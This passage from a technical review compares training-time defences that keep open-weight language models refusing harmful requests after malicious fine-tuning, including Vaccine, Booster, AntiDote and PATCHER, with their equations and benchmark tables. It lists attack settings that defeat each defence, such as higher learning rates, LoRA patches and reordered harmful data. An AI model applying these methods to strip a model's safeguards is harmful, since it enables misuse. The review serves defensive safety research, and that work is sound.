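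Most of these defences come from research on fine-tuning services, where a company keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model on data that a customer uploads. The attacker can only add harmful examples to that data, while the company chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses all of these, so a defence's success in a fine-tuning service is weak evidence that it would protect an open-weight model.

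### Bounded changes to activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on data with a growing share of harmful examples. The larger the share, the further the model's activations on its old safety examples moved, and they suspect that this drift is why refusals fail. If fine-tuning adds a matrix $\tilde W$ to a layer's weights, the layer's output on an input $x$ shifts by $\tilde W x$. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep refusing under the worst shift of limited size:

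$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w,\epsilon).$$

Here $\epsilon$ collects the shifts added to the layers' outputs, $\rho$ is the radius of the permitted change, and $L$ is the prediction loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. Treating the loss as linear over this small distance gives the worst shift directly. For layer $l$ with output $e_l$, it is

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert},$$

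where the denominator covers all layers together. One pass finds the shift and a second trains the model with the shift in place. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces the memory this takes by shifting only selected layers.

The main test mixed harmful examples into 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe, similar to the attack success rate. With 5% harmful examples, the score was 42.8% for Vaccine and 52.6% for ordinary safety training. With 20%, the gap shrank to 3.4 points. The Vaccine model scored 43.8% before any customer fine-tuning, so its refusals were weak from the start.

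Changing the radius changed the result, here with 10% harmful examples:

| Radius $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 54.4% | 56.8% | 54.4% | 49.0% | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| Accuracy on the customer's task | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 89.0% |

Ordinary safety training scored 55.2% in the same setting, so a radius of 1 or less gave no clear protection. A larger radius prepares the model for larger drift but makes the customer's model less accurate. The direction of the shift matters too. When Huang and colleagues used random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 37.2%, accuracy on the two-way classification task fell to 56.4%, close to guessing.

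### Bounded changes to weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, let the adversary change the weights themselves. They had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model, and found that a single pass over 20 to 60 of the unlearned examples could bring back harmful answers. Their defence solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

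where the forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has unlearned the material, and $\ell_r$ is the loss on text whose knowledge it should keep. The same linear shortcut gives the adversary's change as $\delta^*=\rho\,\nabla\ell_f/\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$. Substituting this into the forget loss shows what the defence penalises:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

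The extra term is large where the forget loss is steep, so training moves towards regions of weight space where that loss is flat. Researchers first used this technique, called sharpness-aware minimisation, to help models generalise to new data. Fan and colleagues report that it consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging the weights over training, also helped.

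The radius again determines what the objective covers. An attack by plain gradient descent is certain to stay inside it only while

$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\lVert\nabla L_{\text{att}}(z_t)\rVert\le\rho.$$

Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. For seven billion weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the step has length $10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84$, so a radius of 1 would cover roughly one step of full-parameter fine-tuning. The protection may extend well beyond the radius because a real attack rarely moves in the worst direction, but the objective provides no guarantee there. Even inside the radius, the defender checks only the one point chosen by the linear approximation.

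In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) added another worst case, over groups of prompts. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on data containing 0%, 10% or 20% harmful examples and tracked which of its old safety prompts it began to answer harmfully. It answered about twice as many harmfully when the data included harmful examples, but these were largely the same prompts each time, even when the customer's task changed. The loss on these prompts was also more sensitive to changes in the weights.

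Their method, VAA, first runs a trial attack to sort the safety prompts into a vulnerable group, which failed at least once, and an invulnerable group. For each group $i$, with safety loss $\ell_i$, it defines

$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i\!\left(\theta+\alpha\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\rVert}\right)$$

and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_i q_i\,f_i(\theta).$$

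The radius is now $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under disturbance. The probabilities $q$ set how often training draws from each group. VAA raises the probability for the group with the higher loss, because the larger invulnerable group would otherwise dominate the gradient. Chen and colleagues report lower harmful scores than earlier defences on four fine-tuning tasks, with no loss of task accuracy. VAA partly restores the worst-case approach that TAR replaced with an average over attacks, but its groups contain different prompts, not different attacks.

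### A single harmful step

Booster simulates one step of the attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, write $f$ for the loss on safe answers and $h$ for the loss on harmful answers, and minimise

$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The bracket is how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ reduces the harmful loss. A small value means the attacker gains little from the step. Each update takes three gradients: one on the safety data and two on the harmful data, before and after the step. Like TAR, Booster uses the first-order approximation to avoid computing the Hessian.

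For a small step, the bracket is roughly $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$. Sharpness-aware unlearning penalises the same quantity if its forget loss is the harmful loss with the sign reversed, so the two adversaries are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Both defences flatten the harmful loss around the released weights. An open-weight attacker can respond by raising the learning rate, but a fine-tuning service's customer cannot.

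In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the sentiment task with 10% harmful examples. They went through the data 20 times in batches of ten, so 2,500 examples took 5,000 steps.

| Harmful score by number of customer examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
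| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

Booster did much better than Vaccine at 1,000 examples, but by 2,500 the model answered half of the harmful prompts. The benefit also depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster lowered the harmfulness score only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

Booster needs very little harmful data. Fifty examples lowered the score to 5.1%, though twenty left it at 54.0%. Booster is much more sensitive to the length of the simulated step. The score was 4.7% at a length of 0.01 and 8.3% at 0.1, but it rose to 72.4% at 0.5, above the 31.8% with no simulated step. Huang and colleagues suggest a step that long no longer resembles real fine-tuning. A defender therefore can't prepare for a longer attack just by making the single step longer.

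*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* provides an outside test of Vaccine and Booster, although its main purpose is to introduce a competing method. The figures are the ASR averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The LoRA attacks used rank 32, which sets the size of the added matrices.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
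| LoRA, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 1.3% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| LoRA, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.5% | 78.7% | 62.7% |
| Harmless examples first, then harmful | 44.5% | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| Harmful examples first, then harmless | 30.2% | 72.6% | 40.9% |

Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in every row, and Booster did worse in the last two. At the lower learning rate, Booster and ordinary safety training both looked almost perfect. Raising the learning rate fivefold removed nearly all of Booster's protection. Booster's developers had run their own attacks at 10⁻⁵.

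Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, arrived at nearly the same training rule as Booster by looking for flat regions of the harmful loss. They define sharpness as the most that the harmful loss can fall within a radius $\rho$:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)=L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

They estimate the minimum with a single normalised step, as Booster does. A model that has fully learned the harmful answers also sits in a flat region, so training on refusals has to keep the harmful loss high. The two goals share each update in the direction

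$$\nabla L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_t\nabla L_{\text{sharp}},\qquad
\lambda_t=\max\!\left\{0,\;\xi-\frac{\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right\},$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals and $\xi$ is the step size. If the refusal gradient already flattens the loss enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that guarantees the required progress, and note that a constant $\lambda_t$ would give back Booster.

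They report that the full two-stage method protects against harmful data while improving accuracy on the customer's task. In the second stage, the company gives suspicious examples less weight during the customer's fine-tuning. An attacker with the model's weights would skip that stage, so the combined result is weak evidence of how well the first stage would work alone.

CTRAP (2026) also takes one harmful step but has the opposite aim for the model that results. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the defender trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. In symbols, with $\theta'$ for the weights after the harmful step and $e$ for the error token, the defender minimises

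$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{general}}}\big[-\log p_{\theta'}(e\mid x)\big].$$

TAR turned out to damage models under attack as a side effect, and CTRAP is designed to make them collapse. This design suits the threat model, but an attacker can train directly against the collapse by mixing ordinary conversation into the harmful data. Harmless fine-tuning could also trigger the collapse if it happens to resemble the harmful step.

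Zloczower and colleagues tested Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster and CTRAP under longer attacks, and every defended model ended up more harmful than at release.

### AntiDote's learned attacker

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork generates LoRA patches for the defended model's layers. The defender then trains the model to prefer safe answers while the patches are in place.

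For a harmful prompt $x$ and a layer $l$, the hypernetwork $H_\phi$ takes the activations $X_l$ that the defended model produces in that layer and returns two matrices:

$$(U_l,V_l)=H_\phi\big(X_l(x)\big),\qquad W_l\leftarrow W_l+V_lU_l.$$

If the layer turns $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers, $U_l$ has size $r\times d_{\text{in}}$ and $V_l$ has size $d_{\text{out}}\times r$. Because the rank $r$ is small, the patch has far fewer free parameters than the layer. The hypernetwork uses an attention mechanism to weigh the activations from different tokens against each other, then processes the result through further layers. Separate output layers produce patches for layers of different sizes.

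The defender doesn't train the full model either. The original weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stay fixed, and the defence consists of a LoRA of rank 16, written $\theta_D$. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the defence and train the hypernetwork to generate more harmful patches.
2. Freeze the hypernetwork and train the defence to keep the patched model safe. Then remove the patch and train the defence on harmless data to preserve the model's general ability.

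Both phases compare a safe answer $y_s$ with a harmful answer $y_h$ to the same prompt. Let

$$m=\log p_{\text{adv}}(y_s\mid x)-\log p_{\text{adv}}(y_h\mid x)$$

be the patched model's preference for the safe one. The hypernetwork maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(-m)]$, which pushes $m$ down, and the defence minimises $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(m)]$, which pushes it up. This is a version of the preference loss TAR uses for refusal, without the comparison to a reference model. The defender's full objective is

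$$L_{\text{safe}}+0.8\,L_{\text{CE}}+0.3\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the defender's loss above. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is ordinary prediction loss on harmless data, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises predictions that drift from those of the original model. The defender computes both without the patch, so that learning to resist the attack does not interfere with measuring general ability.

Generating a patch takes one run of the hypernetwork instead of many steps of fine-tuning. The process is also differentiable from start to finish, so the defender doesn't need a first-order approximation. Sanyal and colleagues consider this a major advantage because the approximation gives biased gradients. But the exact gradient describes how the hypernetwork would respond to a change in the model, and a real fine-tuning run may respond differently.

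### The tests of AntiDote and the 27.4%

Sanyal and colleagues trained AntiDote on ten open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon, Aya, Gemma and Mistral families. They then fine-tuned each model on data with 20% harmful examples. These are the harmful scores afterwards for five of the ten:

| Model | Ordinary safety training | TAR | Vaccine | Booster | AntiDote |
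|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.6B | 31.5% | 24.1% | 26.5% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 29.8% | 32.7% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.8% | 30.4% | 34.0% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

AntiDote had the lowest score on nine of the ten models, and Booster was slightly better on Aya. On Gemma-3-27B, AntiDote reduced the score from 44.2% to 9.8%, which is the 78% improvement that Sanyal and colleagues highlight. Booster achieved about nine tenths of that reduction with a single simulated step. The attack here may have been mild, since Booster did little better than ordinary safety training against the stronger LoRA attack described above, although the two tests used different models. The conference paper does not specify how many steps the attack ran, or whether it trained all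 the weights or a LoRA.

A separate test used 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts, manipulation of activations and direct changes to the weights. Sanyal and colleagues discuss only four by name, all of them prompts. AntiDote did well against role-playing and adversarial suffixes (strings of text added to a request), but Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against hypothetical framing and distracting instructions. Sanyal and colleagues' explanation is that the hypernetwork detects abnormal activations and can miss harmless-looking prompts. This can't be literally true, because the hypernetwork is used only in training and is not part of the released model.

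The abstract claims that AntiDote is up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences, without defining the percentage. Ray's online summary, *Antidote(research paper)*, connects it to the 52 attacks, but the results for individual attacks appear only as a coloured chart. The figure does match one comparison in the fine-tuning test. On Gemma-3-27B, Booster scored 13.5% and AntiDote 9.8%, and

$$\frac{13.5-9.8}{13.5}\approx27.4\%.$$

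If this is the source, the percentage is a relative reduction in harmful answers compared with the best rival on one model, equivalent to 3.7 percentage points. "Up to" would then be wrong, because the same calculation gives 37.0% for the smallest Qwen model. For Aya, the result is slightly worse than the best rival's.

AntiDote claims a capability loss of less than 0.5%. Its average accuracy after fine-tuning on each of four benchmarks was 66.4%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary safety training. It scored higher on three of them and 0.6 points lower on PrOntoQA, a test of logical reasoning. This loss is far smaller than TAR's. However, the fine-tuning could have repaired some damage, and the comparison does not show how well the released model writes before anyone trains it further.

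### Low-rank patches and full-parameter fine-tuning

Sanyal and colleagues want to protect against an attacker who can train every weight, but their inner adversary trains only a low-rank update to each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-16 update has 131,072 trainable parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the layer itself.

The restriction may matter less than it appears from these numbers. LoRA attacks were the most effective against TAR's biosecurity model, so low-rank changes can do serious harm. The hypernetwork can also make a new patch for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights that has to work for all of them. In principle, the hypernetwork could therefore do at least as much harm as any fixed patch of the same rank.

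In practice the hypernetwork has to find those patches, and there is no evidence of how close it comes to the worst one. Its input also comes from the model being defended, so training can lower that model's loss by changing its activations so that the hypernetwork generates poor patches, without making the model harder to fine-tune. Retraining the hypernetwork regularly reduces this problem but may not remove it.

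The low rank of the defence sets a firmer limit on its protection. The defence changes a layer's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+D$, where $D$ has rank at most 16. An attacker can add $-D+Q$, where $Q$ is any other patch of rank 16. This sum has rank at most 32 and changes the weights to $W_0+Q$. A LoRA of rank 32 on the same layers can therefore reach every model that a LoRA of rank 16 could reach from the undefended weights. These models may still be hard to find by fine-tuning, and all of the protection has to come from that difficulty. The same argument applies to Vaccine and Booster in the main experiments, which also trained their defences as LoRAs.

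An outside test with long full-parameter attacks would help settle the question. Zloczower and colleagues include AntiDote in their classification of fifteen defences, but it is not among the six they tested.

The table below compares these adversaries with TAR's. It measures compute in gradient passes per update of the defended model, and ordinary safety training needs one.

| Defence | Form of the inner adversary | Cost per update | What it leaves out |
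|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Worst shift in activations within a radius | 2 passes | Harmful training data; drift beyond the radius |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Worst change in weights within a radius | 2 passes on the forget loss, 1 on the retain loss | Everything after roughly the first step |
| VAA | Worst change in weights within a radius, for the weaker group of prompts | 2 passes, plus one trial attack beforehand | Longer attacks; prompts that the trial attack misclassifies |
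| Booster | One normalised step on harmful data | 3 passes | Later steps; higher learning rates |
| Antibody, first stage | One normalised step on harmful data | About 3 passes | The same as Booster |
| CTRAP | One harmful step, after which the model should fail | About 3 passes | Attackers who train on ordinary conversation as well |
| AntiDote | LoRA patch from a trained hypernetwork | No fine-tuning steps, but the hypernetwork needs its own training | The course of a real fine-tuning run; changes of higher rank |
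| TAR | 64 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning | 64 attack steps, plus gradients along the way | LoRA; unfamiliar learning rates and schedules |

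## PATCHER, which lengthens the simulated attack

The defences in the previous section save compute by simulating less of the attack, whereas PATCHER simulates longer attacks and saves compute by using each one many times. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER in June 2026 and also supplied the outside tests of Vaccine and Booster. PATCHER is designed to defend against full-parameter fine-tuning, and its developers expected the defence to last longer if the simulated attack was closer in length to a real one.

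### One attack for a thousand updates

Training has 15 rounds, each with these steps:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, $\delta=\theta_{\text{att}}-\theta$, is the attack vector, with one number for every weight in the model.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both as it stands and with $\delta$ added to its weights. Keep $\delta$ fixed throughout.
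4. Discard $\delta$ and start the next round from the updated model.

The loss in the third step is

$$L(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the usual prediction loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, divides the weight between the released model and the attacked one. Because $\delta$ is a constant here, the gradient at $\theta+\delta$ applies directly to $\theta$, which is the first-order approximation again. At the start of a round, $\theta+\delta$ is exactly the attacked model. A thousand updates later the released weights have moved and the vector has not, so $\theta+\delta$ is only a guess at where the same attack would now end.

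A full PATCHER run takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack and 15,000 steps of defence. If it ran a new 300-step attack before every defence update, as TAR does with 64-step attacks, it would need 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER's simulated attack has more steps than TAR's but covers fewer examples, because its batches are smaller. Its 300 steps cover 1,200 examples in batches of 4, while TAR's original 64 steps covered 4,096 in batches of 64.

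PATCHER protects a refusal safeguard, and its developers tested it only by counting harmful answers, so the results are not evidence that this kind of training can keep dangerous knowledge hidden.

### Two bounds on the gradient error

PATCHER's developers also analysed how far its gradient can be from the correct one. Write $g$ for the true gradient of the safe loss through a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, and $\hat g$ for the gradient that the defender uses instead. The relative error is

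$$\sigma=\frac{\lVert g-\hat g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

A defender who replaced the gradient with zero would have an error of exactly 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing useful.

Proposition 1 covers the length of the attack. If the defender simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, no more than the real attacker runs, then for a small learning rate $\eta$

$$\sigma\le\eta\Big[M_{\text{att}}\,T_{\text{test}}+M_{\text{safe}}\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\Big]+O(\eta^2).$$

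$M_{\text{att}}$ and $M_{\text{safe}}$ are the largest curvatures of the attacker's loss and the safe loss. $G$ limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's at the same weights. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW.

Simulating a longer attack reduces the difference $T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}}$, which is zero when the two lengths match. Even then, the bound contains $\eta M_{\text{att}}T_{\text{test}}$, which grows with the length of the real attack. For matching lengths, the exact bound is the one already given for the first-order approximation, $(1-\eta M_{\text{att}})^{-T_{\text{test}}}-1$. For a 2,000-step attack, this stays below 1 only if $\eta M_{\text{att}}$ is under about 0.00035. At 0.01, the value in the one-parameter example, it exceeds 500 million. Proposition 1 is therefore a reason to lengthen the simulated attack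 when the real one has a known length, but not a reason to think that a defender can keep up with longer and longer attacks by simulating all of their steps.

Proposition 2 covers the reuse of attack vectors. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks both last $T$ steps, and bounds the error after $k$ updates with the same vector:

$$\sigma(\theta_k)\le B+\eta^2M_{\text{att}}M_{\text{safe}}\,T\,k+O(\eta^3),\qquad B=(1-\eta M_{\text{att}})^{-T}-1.$$

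$B$ is the error that a fresh vector would already have. Reusing a vector adds an error proportional to $\eta^2$, which can still be significant over many updates because it is about $\eta M_{\text{safe}}k$ times the leading part of $B$. With $\eta M_{\text{safe}}=0.001$ and a thousand updates, the added error is as large as that leading part. The proof relies on the vector changing slowly as the released weights move, and on those weights not moving far in $k$ steps.

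The proof also contains an exact bound:

$$\sigma(\theta_k)\le\frac{1+B}{1-R}-1,\qquad R=\big((1+\eta M_{\text{att}})^T-1\big)\big((1-\eta M_{\text{safe}})^{-k}-1\big),$$

which holds as long as $R<1$. This makes it possible to compare the theory with the experiments on reuse. The second column below is an illustration that sets both products of learning rate and curvature to 0.001, with $T=300$. The other columns are measured attack success rates after fine-tuning.

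| Updates per attack vector | Bound on $\sigma$ (illustration) | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 0.75 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.39 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

In both sets of figures, going from 200 to 500 updates per vector does little harm, and going to 1,000 does more. This agreement may be luck, since 0.001 is an assumed value and the real attack was much longer than 300 steps. PATCHER's main results use 1,000 updates per vector, which takes the least compute of the three settings but also protects the least. With the total held at 15,000 updates, using 200 per vector would need 75 simulated attacks instead of 15. A developer with enough compute to run them might halve the AdvBench figure.

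### The main test and its judge

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. To keep earlier safety training from influencing the comparison, PATCHER's developers started from the base model, used the public Alpaca dataset to teach it to follow instructions, and then applied each defence. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 800 school mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

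| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

PATCHER was the only defence to beat ordinary safety training. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because both methods trained on the same safe answers for 15,000 updates, and PATCHER added the harmful data and the attack vector.

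However, the attack closely resembled the one simulated in training. It used the same learning rate and batch size, and its harmful examples came from another part of the same collection. The main differences were that it ran longer and mixed in mathematics. When the harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, PATCHER's average reduction compared with the next-best method fell to 36.9%. With ToxicDPO, the dataset that TAR's developers used in their own refusal tests, it fell to 19.8%. The model attacked with ToxicDPO answered 71.4% of the AdvBench requests and 57.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, but only 15.7% of the BeaverTails requests, which come from the same collection as the training data. Much of the protection seems to depend on the attacker using data similar to the defender's.

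The size of the advantage also depends on the language model that grades the answers. The main results come from Qwen3-Max and count only its top score of 5 as harmful. PATCHER's developers repeated the grading with a looser threshold and with four other models. These are averages over the three sets of requests:

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, score of 5 | 51.1% | 20.9% |
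| Qwen3-Max, score of 4 or 5 | 63.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER ranks first with every judge, but its lead over ordinary safety training is 30 points with Qwen3-Max and between 3 and 6 points with each of the other four. Those four judges found far fewer harmful answers from the model with ordinary safety training than Qwen3-Max did, while PATCHER's score changed much less.

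A student labelled 650 of the answers by hand, and the labels give some support to Qwen3-Max's verdicts. The student marked 137 answers as harmful and Qwen3-Max marked 139, with 108 in common. Qwen3-Max's total was therefore about right, even though more than a fifth of its "harmful" verdicts were wrong. These counts pool the answers, so they do not show whether the mistakes favoured either method. I trust the ranking more than the 67.5% reduction on AdvBench that PATCHER's developers highlight.

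### Longer simulated attacks and the balance between the two losses

PATCHER gave no robust protection with a simulated attack of 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the attack grew to 300 steps, and much less beyond that. Tamirisa and colleagues had found steady gains for TAR between 8 and 64 steps, without reaching a point where the gains shrank.

PATCHER's developers consider the improvement close to what Proposition 1 suggests. The proposition's bound predicts the direction of the improvement but can't explain its size. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the difference in length between the real and simulated attacks from 1,950 steps to 1,700. To first order in the learning rate, that lowers the bound by at most 13%, whatever the constants are. More likely, 50 steps in batches of four, or 200 examples, barely change the model, so the attack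 vector contains little for the defender to train against. The developers did measure how far the simulated attack moved the weights, which would be the natural quantity to compare with protection.

They suggest that the levelling-off after 300 steps occurs because simulated and real attacks use different data and move further apart the longer they run. If so, making the simulated attacks more varied would help more than adding steps.

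The balance $\alpha$ matters because the vector $\delta$ stays fixed for 1,000 updates, which gives the defender a shortcut. Shifting the weights by $-\delta$ makes $\theta+\delta$ equal to the safe model from the start of the round. This lowers the loss at the attacked point but only cancels one known displacement. The released model would then be that safe model shifted by $-\delta$, which might not work at all. The term $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ discourages this shortcut, and replacing the vector each round limits how much the shortcut helps.

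The experiments are consistent with this risk. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 steadily lowered the attack success rate, but at 1 the released model could become incoherent. At 0.5, the safe loss was almost the same with and without the vector. At higher values it was much lower with the vector, so the model had become better at refusing in its attacked state than in its released one. PATCHER's developers call this unstable training and chose 0.5 to avoid it.

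The defender also seems to learn more than how to cancel individual vectors. Each round's attack starts from a new model and draws its own random harmful examples. Over the rounds, these attacks raised the safe loss more and more slowly, and eventually more slowly than the same attack did on an ordinary safety-trained model. The attacker's loss on harmful answers also stayed higher during the attack, although PATCHER never trains on that loss directly. Training against old vectors therefore helped against new ones, at least when both came from the same dataset.

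### Time and memory

PATCHER's developers measured what each defence costs to train:

| Defence | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 hours | 35.0 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.33 hours | 35.5 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 hours | 54.3 GB |
| TAR | 2.50 hours | 70.6 GB |
| PATCHER | 2.25 hours | 44.1 GB |
| PATCHER, parallel version | 1.55 hours | 91.0 GB |

PATCHER's running time follows from the number of passes it makes through the model. Each defensive update needs two passes, one with the attack vector and one without, so 15,000 updates take 30,000 passes. The 4,500 attack steps add one pass each, for a total of 34,500, or 2.3 times as many as ordinary safety training. PATCHER's 300-step adversary takes less time overall than Booster's single step because Booster repeats its step for every update and PATCHER does not. Most of the extra memory holds the attack vector.

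The parallel version runs the attack and the defence at the same time on separate processors. The defender publishes a copy of the model every 1,000 steps, the attacker fine-tunes that copy for 500 steps, and the defender calculates a new vector when the attack finishes. By then the attacked copy is out of date. The delay hardly affected the AdvBench result, which rose from 18.2% to 19.0%, but the BeaverTails result rose from 18.1% to 26.1%. The parallel version finishes sooner but uses more hardware, so it may not save a developer money.

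### Larger models and changed attacks

PATCHER also beat ordinary safety training on two larger models, but the attacked models were less safe:

| Model | Ordinary safety training, AdvBench | PATCHER, AdvBench | Ordinary safety training, average of three sets | PATCHER, average of three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 18.2% | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 33.1% | 54.4% | 28.2% |
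| Llama3-8B | 90.7% | 56.4% | 76.8% | 46.0% |

On average, PATCHER removed 59% of the harmful answers from the smallest model, 48% from the middle one and 40% from the largest. The models come from different families, so size may not explain the decline. Even with PATCHER, the largest model answered more than half of the AdvBench requests after the attack.

The other tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter model again. Across attacks with different proportions of harmful data, PATCHER reduced the attack success rate by an average of 59.0% on AdvBench, 44.0% on BeaverTails and 48.2% on HEx-PHI, compared with ordinary safety training. It helped most when between 5% and 50% of the attacker's data was harmful. Across attacks of different lengths, the corresponding reductions were 51.4%, 40.5% and 44.1%, and PATCHER's advantage did not shrink as the attack got longer.

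That last result is encouraging, but the longer attacks repeated the same fixed set of examples. PATCHER became weaker when the attacker had more examples, with an average reduction of 42.9% on AdvBench across different dataset sizes. Its developers suggest that larger datasets produce noisier, more varied paths through weight space. Someone who downloads an open-weight model would have little trouble collecting more examples.

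They also tested adaptive attacks, which change the fine-tuning method in ways that an informed attacker might try. The figures are averages over the three sets of requests. The published results include the spread across random seeds only for the first row, so small differences may not mean much.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 51.1% | 20.9% |
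| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| RMSProp, an older adaptive optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Muon, a newer optimiser | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Batches of 8 examples | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Batches of 16 examples | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) instead of mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Gradual increase in learning rate at the start | 38.9% | 23.9% |
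| Harmless data first, then harmful | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| Harmful data first, then harmless | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| Preference training ($\beta=0.1$), then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Preference training ($\beta=0.5$), then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Training away refusals for 200 steps, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.5% | 61.0% |
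| LoRA of rank 128, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.9% | 63.3% |

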